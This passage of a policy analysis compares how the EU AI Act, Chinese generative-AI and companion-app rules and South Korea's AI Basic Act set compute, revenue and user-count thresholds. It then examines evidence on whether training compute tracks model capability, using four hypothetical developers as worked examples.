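The AI Act caps fines for most violations at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide yearly revenue. The higher figure applies to large companies, and the lower to SMEs and now small mid-caps. A small mid-cap with €100 million in revenue could previously have been fined up to €15 million, and its maximum is now €3 million. For prohibited practices, small mid-caps are still treated like large companies, so the same company could be fined up to €35 million. An SME would owe at most 7 per cent of its revenue for the same violation.

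EU lawmakers extended the relief to soften a notch, because they did not want companies to face the rules for large enterprises as soon as they outgrew the SME category. The Commission estimated that its original proposal would make compliance easier for another 8,250 companies. The notch remains, now at a larger company size, but it is much smaller than the one at $500 million in California. A company that crosses it has more paperwork and larger potential fines, but the basic requirements for its products stay the same.

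Most of this relief concerns high-risk systems, so it does little for a small company that trains a general-purpose model. The lower fines do not apply either. Article 101, which covers model providers, sets the maximum at 3 per cent of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and makes no exception for SMEs. B could owe €15 million, most of its yearly revenue.

The exemption for open-source models does not depend on the size of the developer. Exempt providers need not prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. To qualify, providers must publish the model's parameters and let anyone use, modify and distribute the model at no charge. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data, and they lose the exemption if the model enters the upper tier. These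 conditions are the same for large companies and start-ups, so a start-up that sells access to its model does not qualify.

### The argument over 10^25

The threshold for systemic risk dates from 2023, and governments began to push for a higher one soon after the model rules took shape. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported revising it and giving providers a way to rebut the classification.

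Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for the upper tier. They think this tier should cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because a regulator can properly assess only a limited number. A threshold of 10^25 would also include older models that they think probably pose no systemic risk. Their forecasts of how many models would pass 10^25 by various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, so the Commission could not easily plan for the work.

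They also propose a review every six months. One option is to keep the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If the largest runs now use about 10^27 operations, this rule would also set the threshold at 10^26. It would keep the number of covered models manageable, but the threshold would rise with the leading companies' training runs, and the duties would stop applying to models that others were still using.

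Erben and colleagues acknowledge that better training methods are a reason to lower the threshold, but they prefer to deal with dangerous smaller models in other ways and to lower it only as a last resort. The Commission's power to designate such models is the obvious alternative, so the case for a higher threshold depends on how actively the Commission uses that power.

In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal Commission note, first seen by MLex, on the Commission's plans for the year. The note listed a review of the compute threshold as a priority and work on the criteria for systemic risk as a lower one. If the Commission raised the threshold without improving those criteria, it would rely more on designation while the basis for designation remained vague.

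CERRE objects to using any single compute threshold. It argues that such thresholds depart from the Act's principle of technological neutrality, under which rules should not favour one technical approach over another. Raising the threshold would not resolve this objection, because a developer that achieved the same capability with less compute would still have fewer duties.

#### Counting users instead

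*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another study in the Joint Research Centre's collection, defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. The researchers are mainly concerned about bias. A model that slightly favours one political view may have little effect on any one person but could shift public opinion if millions use it, even if the model is not advanced. They consider such harm less severe than a catastrophe caused by a highly capable model, but say it is almost certainly happening already.

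Röttger and colleagues propose that companies above a certain number of users report monthly user figures for each model they make available, whether or not they developed it. The Commission would add up each model's figures across companies. They expect the reporting threshold to be in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies, and suggest that reach should count towards systemic risk only when a model has millions of users. They reject reporting thresholds based on employees or revenue because a small company may have many users.

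Measuring reach is harder for models that other companies build into their products. A developer may see only one business customer when a million people use that customer's app. Röttger and colleagues would therefore also collect figures from the app company, and accept some double counting. They reject download counts because downloads do not show how many people use a model, and surveys because most people do not know which model they are using. They leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand these usage figures.

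A reach criterion would suit C's app better than a compute threshold does, but it might not give C any new duties. The proposal counts the users of every product built on a model towards that model's total. If regulators treated C's version as the same model, C's two million users could help move the original developer into the upper tier, and C would only have to report them.

#### What the Commission has done

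The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless there is an objection from the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments. It can raise or lower the figure and add benchmarks and other indicators of capability. By contrast, the official in charge of the thresholds under the FRONTIER Act could only raise them.

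In July 2025 the Commission planned to brief national governments that September on an update to the 10^25 FLOP threshold. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. The Digital Omnibus did not change the threshold, the procedure for contesting it or the criteria for designation. When the Commission gained the power to fine providers in August 2026, it was therefore still using a threshold that it had marked for review.

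### The four developers under the AI Act

The table assumes that all four developers offer their models or products in the EU.

| Developer | Duties for its model | Duties for its product |
|---|---|---|
| A: large lab | All upper-tier duties | Its chatbot must identify itself as AI |
| B: funded start-up | All upper-tier duties | Depends on how it presents the model to users |
| C: companion-app company | None as a model provider | Its chatbot must identify itself as AI and may not manipulate users in prohibited ways |
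| D: university group | Probably none | None unless someone uses the model in a regulated way |

A and B have the same duties for their models, though A has a thousand times B's revenue. B's preview counts even if B sells it to only a few firms, as long as one of them is in the EU. B could contest the presumption, but it would have difficulty showing that its model is far behind the most advanced ones, because the model used 30 times the compute threshold and more than half as much compute as A's.

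C has no duties in the United States under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, but it has several in Europe. The Commission lists AI companions among the products that must disclose that they are AI. The Act also bans harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, which matters for an app whose users may include children and people in distress. If the app inferred emotions from users' faces or voices, it might also count as high-risk. As an SME, C could be fined at most 7 per cent of its revenue for using a prohibited practice, which is $210,000, or about 10 cents for each registered user. The authorities could also order C to change the app or withdraw it.

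D used 2 × 10^24 FLOP, 20 times the indicator for a general-purpose model, but its model falls outside that category because it produces only DNA or protein sequences, not language, images or video. The guidelines exclude a weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP on similar grounds. The Commission could not designate D's model either, however dangerous it was, because it can designate only general-purpose models. If D added the ability to answer a wide range of questions in ordinary language, the model would probably enter the first tier, and the Commission could then move it to the second.

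## Chinese rules and their user-count triggers

China's main AI rules have no compute or revenue threshold. Most of them apply once a company offers an AI service to the public, so a two-person firm with a chatbot app has duties that a rich laboratory doesn't have if it keeps its model in-house. A few rules also have user-count thresholds, mostly to determine when a provider needs another check.

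### Services offered to the public

The central text is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued with six other agencies. The measures cover anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in China. Companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt.

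Public access is a reasonable guide to some harms, such as false news or a chatbot's effect on its users, but a poor guide to dangers that arise before the public has access. A developer could train a model with 10^27 operations, use it only for its own research and have the parameters stolen without ever coming under the Interim Measures. California's SB 53 would cover the same developer from the start of training.

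Two related sets of rules also have no exemption for small providers. The CAC's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis* (2022) regulate online services that use algorithms to generate or alter content, including deepfakes, and apply to anyone who provides such a service in China. Under the second set, in force since September 2025, providers must label AI-generated content, with a visible label on content that might mislead people and a hidden one in the file's data. They must also follow a technical standard that SESEC, a European standards project in China, identifies as GB 45438-2025.

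### Filing and registration

A service needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing if it has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", as Xie and Zhao (2023) explain in *A Preliminary Analysis of Algorithm Filing and Security Assessment Requirements for Generative AI Services*. The phrase comes from older rules on forums, chat groups and live streams, which people can use to spread opinions or organise. It describes what a service makes possible, so it can apply to a new chatbot with few users.

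The algorithm registry dates from March 2022. Providers must submit details of their algorithm and a self-assessment within ten working days of launching a service. In July 2026, China Briefing, a business news service, put the total at more than 6,000 filings. Generative AI products need a second filing. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call this "dual filing", in which the provider files the algorithm with the central CAC and the generative AI service with the CAC's provincial office.

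The second filing involves more work. A 2024 technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee required providers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and a list of at least 10,000 keywords for detecting banned content. At least 90 per cent of the sampled answers had to be acceptable. These minimums were the same for every provider, which makes them a clear example of the fixed costs Bradford described. A national standard has since replaced the document. According to the introduction to CSET's English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the standard adds detail on keeping personal information and unlicensed copyrighted work out of training data, but regulators may struggle to enforce its stricter parts in such a competitive industry.

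Small companies can hire agents to help with generative AI filings. China Briefing reports quotes of 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) per filing. The top price is less than 0.4 per cent of the yearly revenue of C, the companion-app company, but it excludes C's staff time and any sales lost while C waits for approval.

A company whose application directly calls a filed model registers with the local regulator instead of making a full filing. It must also display the model's name and filing number in the app or on its product page, according to the CAC's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services (September to October 2026)* (2026). The table combines the CAC's latest totals with those in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

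| | End of 2025 | End of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI services filed | 748 | 1,245 |
| Applications registered | 435 | 955 |

In 2025 providers completed 446 filings and 330 registrations. In September and October 2026 registrations outnumbered filings, 224 to 133, so most new entrants now use registration, the easier route.

This relief depends on a company's role, not its size. A multinational that calls a filed model qualifies for the relief, but a start-up that trains its own model does not. The approach avoids repeating tests on the same model, but it works less well when a company changes the model, because a fine-tuned version may behave differently from the one the regulator saw. The provider of a fine-tuned version probably needs a full filing.

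App stores do some of the enforcement. According to Xie and Zhao, one leading store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, and told a developer that its app lacked the necessary permits. Many products still seem to reach users without filing or registration. In July 2026 the CAC said that the first stage of a campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to *AI Monthly* (2026), a digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. That is over six times the number of services and applications on the two lists, so most of these products cannot have been on either list, though they may have broken other rules too.

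### User counts in the companion rules

The clearest scale trigger in Chinese AI law is in the rules on AI companions, which the CAC issued in draft in December 2025. The final version, which took effect on 15 July 2026, covers services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. It excludes customer-service bots, study aids and work assistants that involve no such interaction.

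Article 22, in the full translation in City-Yuwa's *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-like Interactive Services* (2026), requires a provider to assess its service's safety and send the report to the provincial regulator when:

- it launches the service or adds human-like features to an existing one;
- new technology changes the service significantly;
- it has at least 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users;
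- the service may endanger national security or the public interest.

Regulators can add other circumstances or order an assessment themselves.

Even a company with 50 users has to assess its service at launch, and reaching either user figure triggers another assessment. The law firm Han Kun (2025) noted that the draft contained no exemptions from the assessment, and the final version has none either.

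The companion rules require a first assessment at launch, so they apply before a service reaches any user threshold. The later assessment can cover information that hardly exists at launch, such as users' ages, time spent on the service, complaints and how the provider handled emergencies. Because the provider has already written one report, reaching 1 million users adds only a small burden.

The trigger's wording leaves some doubt about when an assessment is due. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes an assessment "upon reaching" the thresholds, but Article 22 lists having that many users as one of the circumstances that require an assessment. Article 22 does not specify how often a provider that stays above the threshold must repeat the assessment. Provincial regulators must review the assessment reports every year.

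The CAC kept the draft's user-count thresholds but relaxed several duties for providers of every size. The draft, which the news site Huanqiu published, would have required users' separate consent before a company trained a model on any of their conversations. The final rules require this consent only for sensitive personal information. The CAC also dropped a requirement to show a pop-up reminder each time a user logged back in, though providers must still make clear that the user is talking to a machine.

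The remaining duties are substantial for a small company. It may not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18, and must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. If a user appears likely to attempt suicide, it must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. App stores must check that a provider has completed its assessment and filings before listing its app. The rules allow some adjustment for size, since a provider's moderation staff and technology should suit the type and scale of its service.

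Where other laws set no penalty, the maximum fine is 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) for serious violations or a refusal to correct them, and 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. These limits are the same for every provider and would hardly affect a large company. Regulators' power to shut down the service is a much stronger threat.

#### Higher thresholds for large platforms

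China's data-protection rules use higher user counts to help identify large platforms, which have extra duties such as publishing a yearly report on how they protect personal information. The Regulations on Network Data Security Management, in force since January 2025, define a large platform as one with at least 50 million registered users or 10 million monthly active users. It must also have a complex business and handle data in ways that significantly affect national security, the economy or people's livelihoods.

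These figures are 50 and 100 times those in the companion rules. The large-platform threshold selects a few companies for closer supervision, much as the EU's Digital Services Act does. The companion threshold triggers a check on a product that may harm people long before it becomes a major platform. Other data rules depend on how many people's information a company handles. At 1 million people, the company must appoint someone responsible for protecting that information, and above 10 million it needs an audit at least every two years.

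### Proposals for tiers and compute thresholds

China has no national AI law. According to China Briefing, the government removed one from its 2025 legislative agenda and chose to rely on pilots, standards and targeted rules. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, said China would speed up work on a comprehensive law and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) mentions no size threshold in the plan.

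Academics have also drafted AI laws. One from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, which DigiChina translated as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), would require permits for activities on a "negative list" of risky kinds of AI and a lighter notification process for the rest.

A second group, including Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law, published a draft in March 2024. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024) highlights the draft's special treatment of "critical AI". This category includes AI used in critical infrastructure, as well as foundation models above a certain level of compute, parameters or use, though the draft gives no numbers. The draft would also reduce or remove liability for people who release free, open-source AI with suitable safeguards, and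 companies of any size could benefit.

Zhang (2026) has since defended the piecemeal approach in *Progressive AI regulation*, arguing that quick responses to specific problems help China keep pace with the technology. The approach suits harms that have already appeared, as with companion apps, but it offers less protection against a catastrophe, because regulators who wait for a concrete problem may act too late.

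Official advisers have come close to proposing a compute threshold. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2024, recommended registering systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach a certain threshold. It gave no figure for that threshold and is not binding. A second version, published in September 2025, added loss of control to the risks it covers, according to China Briefing.

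In July 2026 the same committee proposed a standard that would sort AI applications into five risk levels. Developers would consider where an application operates, what it does and how capable and autonomous it is, then estimate the likelihood and severity of harm. The application would receive the strictest level that applied. A tiny company's medical tool could therefore receive a higher level than a large company's writing assistant. The standard would probably be voluntary, but China Briefing notes that regulators often use such standards to judge compliance with binding laws. The consultation runs until September 2027.

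Some Chinese scholars have proposed finer distinctions than the current rules make, though not ones based on company size. *AI Legislation in China* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, objects to strict, uniform regulation that overlooks differences in capability and use. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Precise Regulation of AI Human-like Interactive Services and Its Realisation*, argue that the companion rules do not make clear enough which companies they regulate, and propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers. Separate duties could help a small app company whose problems originate in a model someone else trained.

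### South Korea's combination of triggers

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, sets compute, revenue and user thresholds for different duties. If a system was trained with at least 10^26 operations and meets criteria on how advanced and risky it is, its developer must assess and reduce its risks and report the results to the science ministry. A foreign company with no office in the country must appoint a local representative if it meets any of three conditions: total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) in the previous year, revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (roughly $7 million), or an average of at least 1 million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of that year. Other duties, such as telling users that a product relies on generative AI, have no size threshold. This division follows the logic of the California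 Report, since the compute threshold identifies potentially dangerous models, while the revenue and user thresholds identify foreign companies with enough business to justify a local contact.

### The four developers under Chinese rules

All four developers in the table are assumed to be based in China, because Latham & Watkins think the companion rules probably do not apply to foreign providers.

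| Developer | Main duties | Effect of its user count |
|---|---|---|
| A: large lab | Security assessment, both filings and labelling | May qualify as a large platform |
| B: funded start-up | Probably none under the generative AI rules | None |
| C: companion-app company | Security assessment, filings, labelling and all the companion rules | Triggers a further safety assessment |
| D: university group | Probably an ethics review | None |

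A has to file because it offers its models to the public. The 5 × 10^26 operations it used don't affect its basic duties. The companion rules apply only if one of its products provides continuing emotional interaction.

B probably falls outside the Interim Measures while its only customers are a few firms, although regulators might decide that some of those customers count as the public. In Europe, the same preview would subject B to every upper-tier duty. If one of B's customers put the model into a public app in China, that customer would need to file or register. Registration is easier, but it would be available only if B's model was already on the list, so B would have a commercial reason to file.

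C, which is not covered by the American laws, has more duties in China than any of the others. Its 2 million registered users are twice the threshold for a further safety assessment, though it would have needed an assessment at launch with any number of users. It must keep minors away from its virtual partners and prepare for users in crisis. It probably also needs a full filing because it fine-tuned its model. Under the 2024 technical document, providers were to build only on foundation models that were already filed, which could have ruled out a foreign open-weight model. The largest fine under the companion rules would be about 1 per cent of C's yearly revenue, compared with up to 7 per cent for a prohibited practice in Europe.

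D does not offer its biology model to the public, so the Interim Measures exempt it. But rules on AI ethics reviews that took effect in March 2026 apply to universities as well as companies (Han Kun, 2026). Universities must set up ethics committees to review their own AI projects, and outside experts must check three high-risk types: systems that join people with machines and strongly affect their minds or health, models that can shape public attitudes, and highly autonomous systems for safety-sensitive settings. D's model does not clearly fit any of these types, so its only reviewers might be D's colleagues at the university.

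## Measurements of how well training compute tracks capability

China's rules mostly don't use compute thresholds, but the heaviest duties in California, the EU and South Korea depend on them. These laws can work as intended only if training compute is a reasonable guide to what a model can do. Researchers debated this in 2024 with little data, and later measurements partly support both sides.

### The dispute in 2024

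*Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) called compute the most suitable measure then available for finding models that deserve a regulator's attention. The paper relied on scaling laws, which researchers found by training models of different sizes. A model trained with more compute predicts text more accurately, and models that predict text more accurately tend to be better at other tasks too. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it, or if many people rely on it and it fails.

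They also pointed to practical advantages: developers know their compute in advance, and a high threshold spares those with little money. They added that developers who cut their compute to escape a rule will generally end up with weaker models.

Heim and Koessler accepted that compute is a crude proxy for risk. They wanted to use it only as a first filter and to base the required precautions on test results. In their view, regulators could demand some precautions in advance if they were willing to drop them later. Pistillo and colleagues made a similar case in a paper for the Institute for Law & AI. According to *Beyond Training*, they defended thresholds as practical but accepted that regulators also need capability tests and monitoring after release.

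The computer scientist Sara Hooker disagreed in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Developers can improve a model in many ways that add nothing to its training compute, and she wrote that these are "completely ignored by compute thresholds". She expected thresholds to become outdated quickly. Heim and Koessler replied that better methods arrive gradually, and that Hooker had misdescribed laws that mostly used thresholds to trigger reporting and testing.

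Heim and Koessler also said that outsiders could check a developer's figures, which is partly true. Cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. But nobody has systematically tested such software against a developer that disguises its work, and the software is less accurate when a developer spreads training over several cloud companies. Cloud billing records also don't cover the computing a company does on its own chips.

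### How fast the compute requirement falls

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites three studies from 2024 to 2026, which estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year.

These rates determine how long a capability stays above a fixed threshold. If a capability needs C operations today, the threshold is T and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then:

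years above the threshold = log(C / T) ÷ log(r)

A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today is at California's threshold, so any improvement in methods would bring the compute it needs below that threshold. That compute would stay above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP for about two years at the slowest rate of improvement and seven months at the fastest. The table gives this case and three others.

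| Compute needed today | Threshold | 3-fold fall a year | 10-fold fall a year | 60-fold fall a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 10^25 (EU) | 25 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| 3 × 10^26 (developer B) | 10^26 (California) | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 5 × 10^26 (developer A) | 10^26 (California) | 18 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| 10^27 | 10^26 (California) | 25 months | 12 months | 7 months |

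B's model would remain covered, because its training compute is fixed. But within a year another developer could train an equally capable model and have no obligations under California's law.

The fastest estimate, a 60-fold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability, is hard to believe as a long-run average, though it may hold for particular skills or short periods. Negotiators settled on the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in late 2023. If the requirement had fallen 60-fold in each of the three years since, a model that needed 10^25 FLOP then would need about 5 × 10^19 now, which a single data-centre chip from 2020 could supply in two days. Nobody is known to have come close to that. At the 3-fold rate, the same model would need about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, a twenty-fifth of the threshold.

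So the change is gradual, as Heim and Koessler said, but still fast compared with legislation. The times in the table apply to developers that know the best methods. Leading laboratories keep many of their methods secret, so a small company may take longer to catch up.

### OpenAI's pretraining data

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published by OpenAI in November 2026, reports how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. These figures are directly relevant to scaling laws. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed the measure as a basis for safety standards that several developers could share.

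Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* how researchers measure a model's loss, or log-perplexity. They give the model a text it has not seen and record the probability it assigns to each token that comes next. They then take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. A lower loss is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50 per cent would have a loss of about 0.69.

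The evaluation organisation METR analysed loss figures for 13 OpenAI models, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to them. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A model that gave correct tokens a typical probability of 50 per cent would reach 51 per cent after a year at the earlier rate and 58 per cent at the later rate.

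The implications for compute thresholds depend on the cause. If OpenAI simply trained much larger models, compute still tracks the quality of pretraining. If it found better methods, a model trained with a given amount of compute is now much more capable than before, and a fixed threshold misses more. OpenAI's chart shows the loss by date, and Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against training compute, which would help separate the two explanations.

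In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks both happened. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. This is a forum comment based on public remarks and guesswork, but it fits the timing. If it is right, the acceleration was partly a one-off.

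The measurement may exaggerate the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the chart could hide some of the earlier progress. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of unseen text is small.

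### Capability gained after pretraining

Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2's pretraining was little better than that of GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. OpenAI's products improved greatly in that time, and he concludes that nearly all the progress came from later stages of training and from reasoning models such as o1.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

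Data from other companies support the same conclusion. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, combines many tests into a single capability index. The index's top score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and laboratories turned to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely fell for most of that period.

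Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI had previously used about 100 times as much for each new numbered generation as for the one before. Epoch AI called GPT-5 an exception and expected growth in training compute to resume. Still, GPT-5 is a clear case of what Hooker described, in which the more capable model used less compute.

These findings count against one of Heim and Koessler's recommendations. They wanted regulators to count only pretraining compute, because fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent and, apart from one small robotics model, at most about 14 per cent in the cases they knew. By mid-2025, as the first section reported, later stages took 10 to 20 per cent. California's SB 53 sensibly counts these stages, so it would cover a developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning.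 But even this total is an imperfect measure of capability, because an operation spent on reinforcement learning may add far more capability than one spent on pretraining. Heim and Koessler cited estimates that improvements after pretraining could be worth a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute.

#### More compute for each answer

A developer can also improve a model's performance by using more compute at inference, when the model answers questions. The model may reason for longer, or write many answers and choose the best. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can replace about 99 per cent of the training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations might then perform like one trained with 10^26. For mathematics and coding, the paper estimates that 100,000 to a million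 times the usual inference compute can reduce the training compute needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

The cost of these answers limits who would use the method. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer with 100 to 1,000 times the compute costs $1 to $10, which is too much for a free chatbot but cheap for someone who needs a single answer to a dangerous question. At a million times the compute, the answer costs $10,000. Barnett adds that if dangerous uses need a lot of inference, they may be possible only on large groups of chips, which governments could monitor more easily than small ones.

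#### Distillation and efficient designs

Distillation lets a developer reuse the compute that went into a stronger model. Pistillo and Villalobos collected several examples. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute. A team of six made Orca by training on answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4, using about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. Another team distilled a version of Meta's Llama 2 with a fiftieth of the original's compute. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators assume distillation can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten.

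This figure is rough because the experiments were not designed to measure compute savings, and some of the examples compare only model sizes. A smaller model that imitates its teacher well on common tasks may still fail on difficult ones.

DeepSeek described the performance of its V3 model as comparable to that of leading closed models, including GPT-4o, but V3's efficient design required much less training compute. According to the company's technical report of December 2024, V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than ten times as much.

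The table brings these estimates together.

| Method | Training compute it may replace |
|---|---|
| One year of better training methods | A factor of 3 to 60 |
| Improvements after pretraining, as estimated in 2023 | A factor of 5 to 20 |
| Distillation | A factor of up to about 10 |
| Enlarging a model that is already partly trained | 20 to 76 per cent |
| 100 to 1,000 times as much inference | A factor of about 100 |

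The effects overlap, so multiplying them together would double-count the overlap. But several can be as large as the tenfold gap between the European and Californian thresholds. Compute is therefore a useful guide to relative capability when one model was trained with 10^23 operations and another with 10^27, but a poor one when both are near a threshold.

### How many models the thresholds cover

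Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will pass each threshold by 2028. They started with Epoch AI's database of notable models and used the 296 entries from 2017 to 2023. The forecast has four main steps:

1. Project the world's total AI compute, which grows by about 4.1 times a year in their central case.
2. Assign 40 per cent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028.
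3. Assume that the largest training run of each year takes between 5 and 50 per cent of that training compute.
4. Divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in the past.

The table summarises 1,000 runs of the calculation with different assumptions. It gives the median number of models above each threshold by the end of each year, and the range that contains 90 per cent of the results.

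| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

Kumar and Manning tested the method on the years 2020 to 2023 and found that every actual count fell within their 90 per cent range. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because they built the forecast with data from the same years.

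Later counts are a better test of the forecast. Epoch AI had found 24 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, close to the forecast's median of 23. By April 2025 it counted about 30 above that threshold and two above 10^26 FLOP, almost exactly what a steady rise towards the median for the end of 2025 would have produced. However, six of the 30 models had appeared in only two months. At that pace the total would have reached about 55 by December 2025, well above the median but within the forecast's range.

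Two reports from 2026 are also consistent with the forecasts. MLex expected tens of models to pass the European threshold within months, and the median forecast is 32 during the year. Sacks estimated that the leading models use about 10^27 operations, and a forecast puts two models above that level. Neither report is a count, and any count has to rely on estimates because many developers do not disclose their compute.

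The number of models with legal duties will differ from these totals because some models are available only in China and others generate only images or video. The database also omits many less prominent models, so the forecasts are probably too low, especially for thresholds far below the frontier.

The burden on small developers depends more on how many companies a threshold covers than on how many models it covers. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fewer than 20 organisations had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, and fewer than 40 had trained one above 10^24. Even the European threshold covered few companies at that time, though their number has probably grown along with the number of models.

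#### The cost of reaching a threshold

Estimates of the cost of a training run at 10^26 operations differ by a factor of less than three.

| Basis of the estimate | Cost of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| Pistillo and Villalobos, from 2024 data | About $100 million |
| Chips at $2 an hour, as in earlier sections | $139 million |
| DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million for V3, scaled up | About $170 million |
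| $130 million for Google's Gemini Ultra (5 × 10^25), scaled up | About $260 million |

A run at 10^25 operations would cost a tenth of these amounts, or $10 million to $26 million, which many venture-funded start-ups can afford. A run at 10^27 would cost $1 billion or more.

These costs are falling. Kumar and Manning use a forecast in which chips become 1.65 times as efficient each year. If prices fall at the same rate, a run of 10^26 operations that costs $139 million today would cost about $31 million in three years, which would weaken Heim and Koessler's argument that compute thresholds spare poorer developers. Training methods are also improving. Even at the slowest estimated rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 27 over the same three years. Together, these trends would reduce the cost of a capability from $139 million to a little over $1 million,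 and its developer would be far below both thresholds.

### Proposed repairs

Regulators could update the thresholds regularly, but there are good reasons both to lower and to raise them. To keep covering the same capability, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 10^25 within two years, even at the slowest estimated rate of progress in training methods. To keep the number of covered models manageable, it would have to rise with the compute used in training runs. Heim and Koessler estimate that this grows about fourfold a year, which would put the threshold at 1.6 × 10^27 after two years. Because training methods would also have improved ninefold, a model just below the new threshold would be exempt even though it could match one that would take 1.4 × 10^28 operations to train today, about 14 times the compute of the current leading models.

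A threshold relative to the largest training run has a similar drawback, but it would make a regulator's workload more predictable. Kumar and Manning expect about 15 new models a year (range 6 to 35) within a factor of ten of the largest one, and this number hardly changes between 2025 and 2028. It stays stable because, in past data, each tenfold step up in size received about ten times as much total compute, but each model in it also needed about ten times as much, so every step contained a similar number of models.

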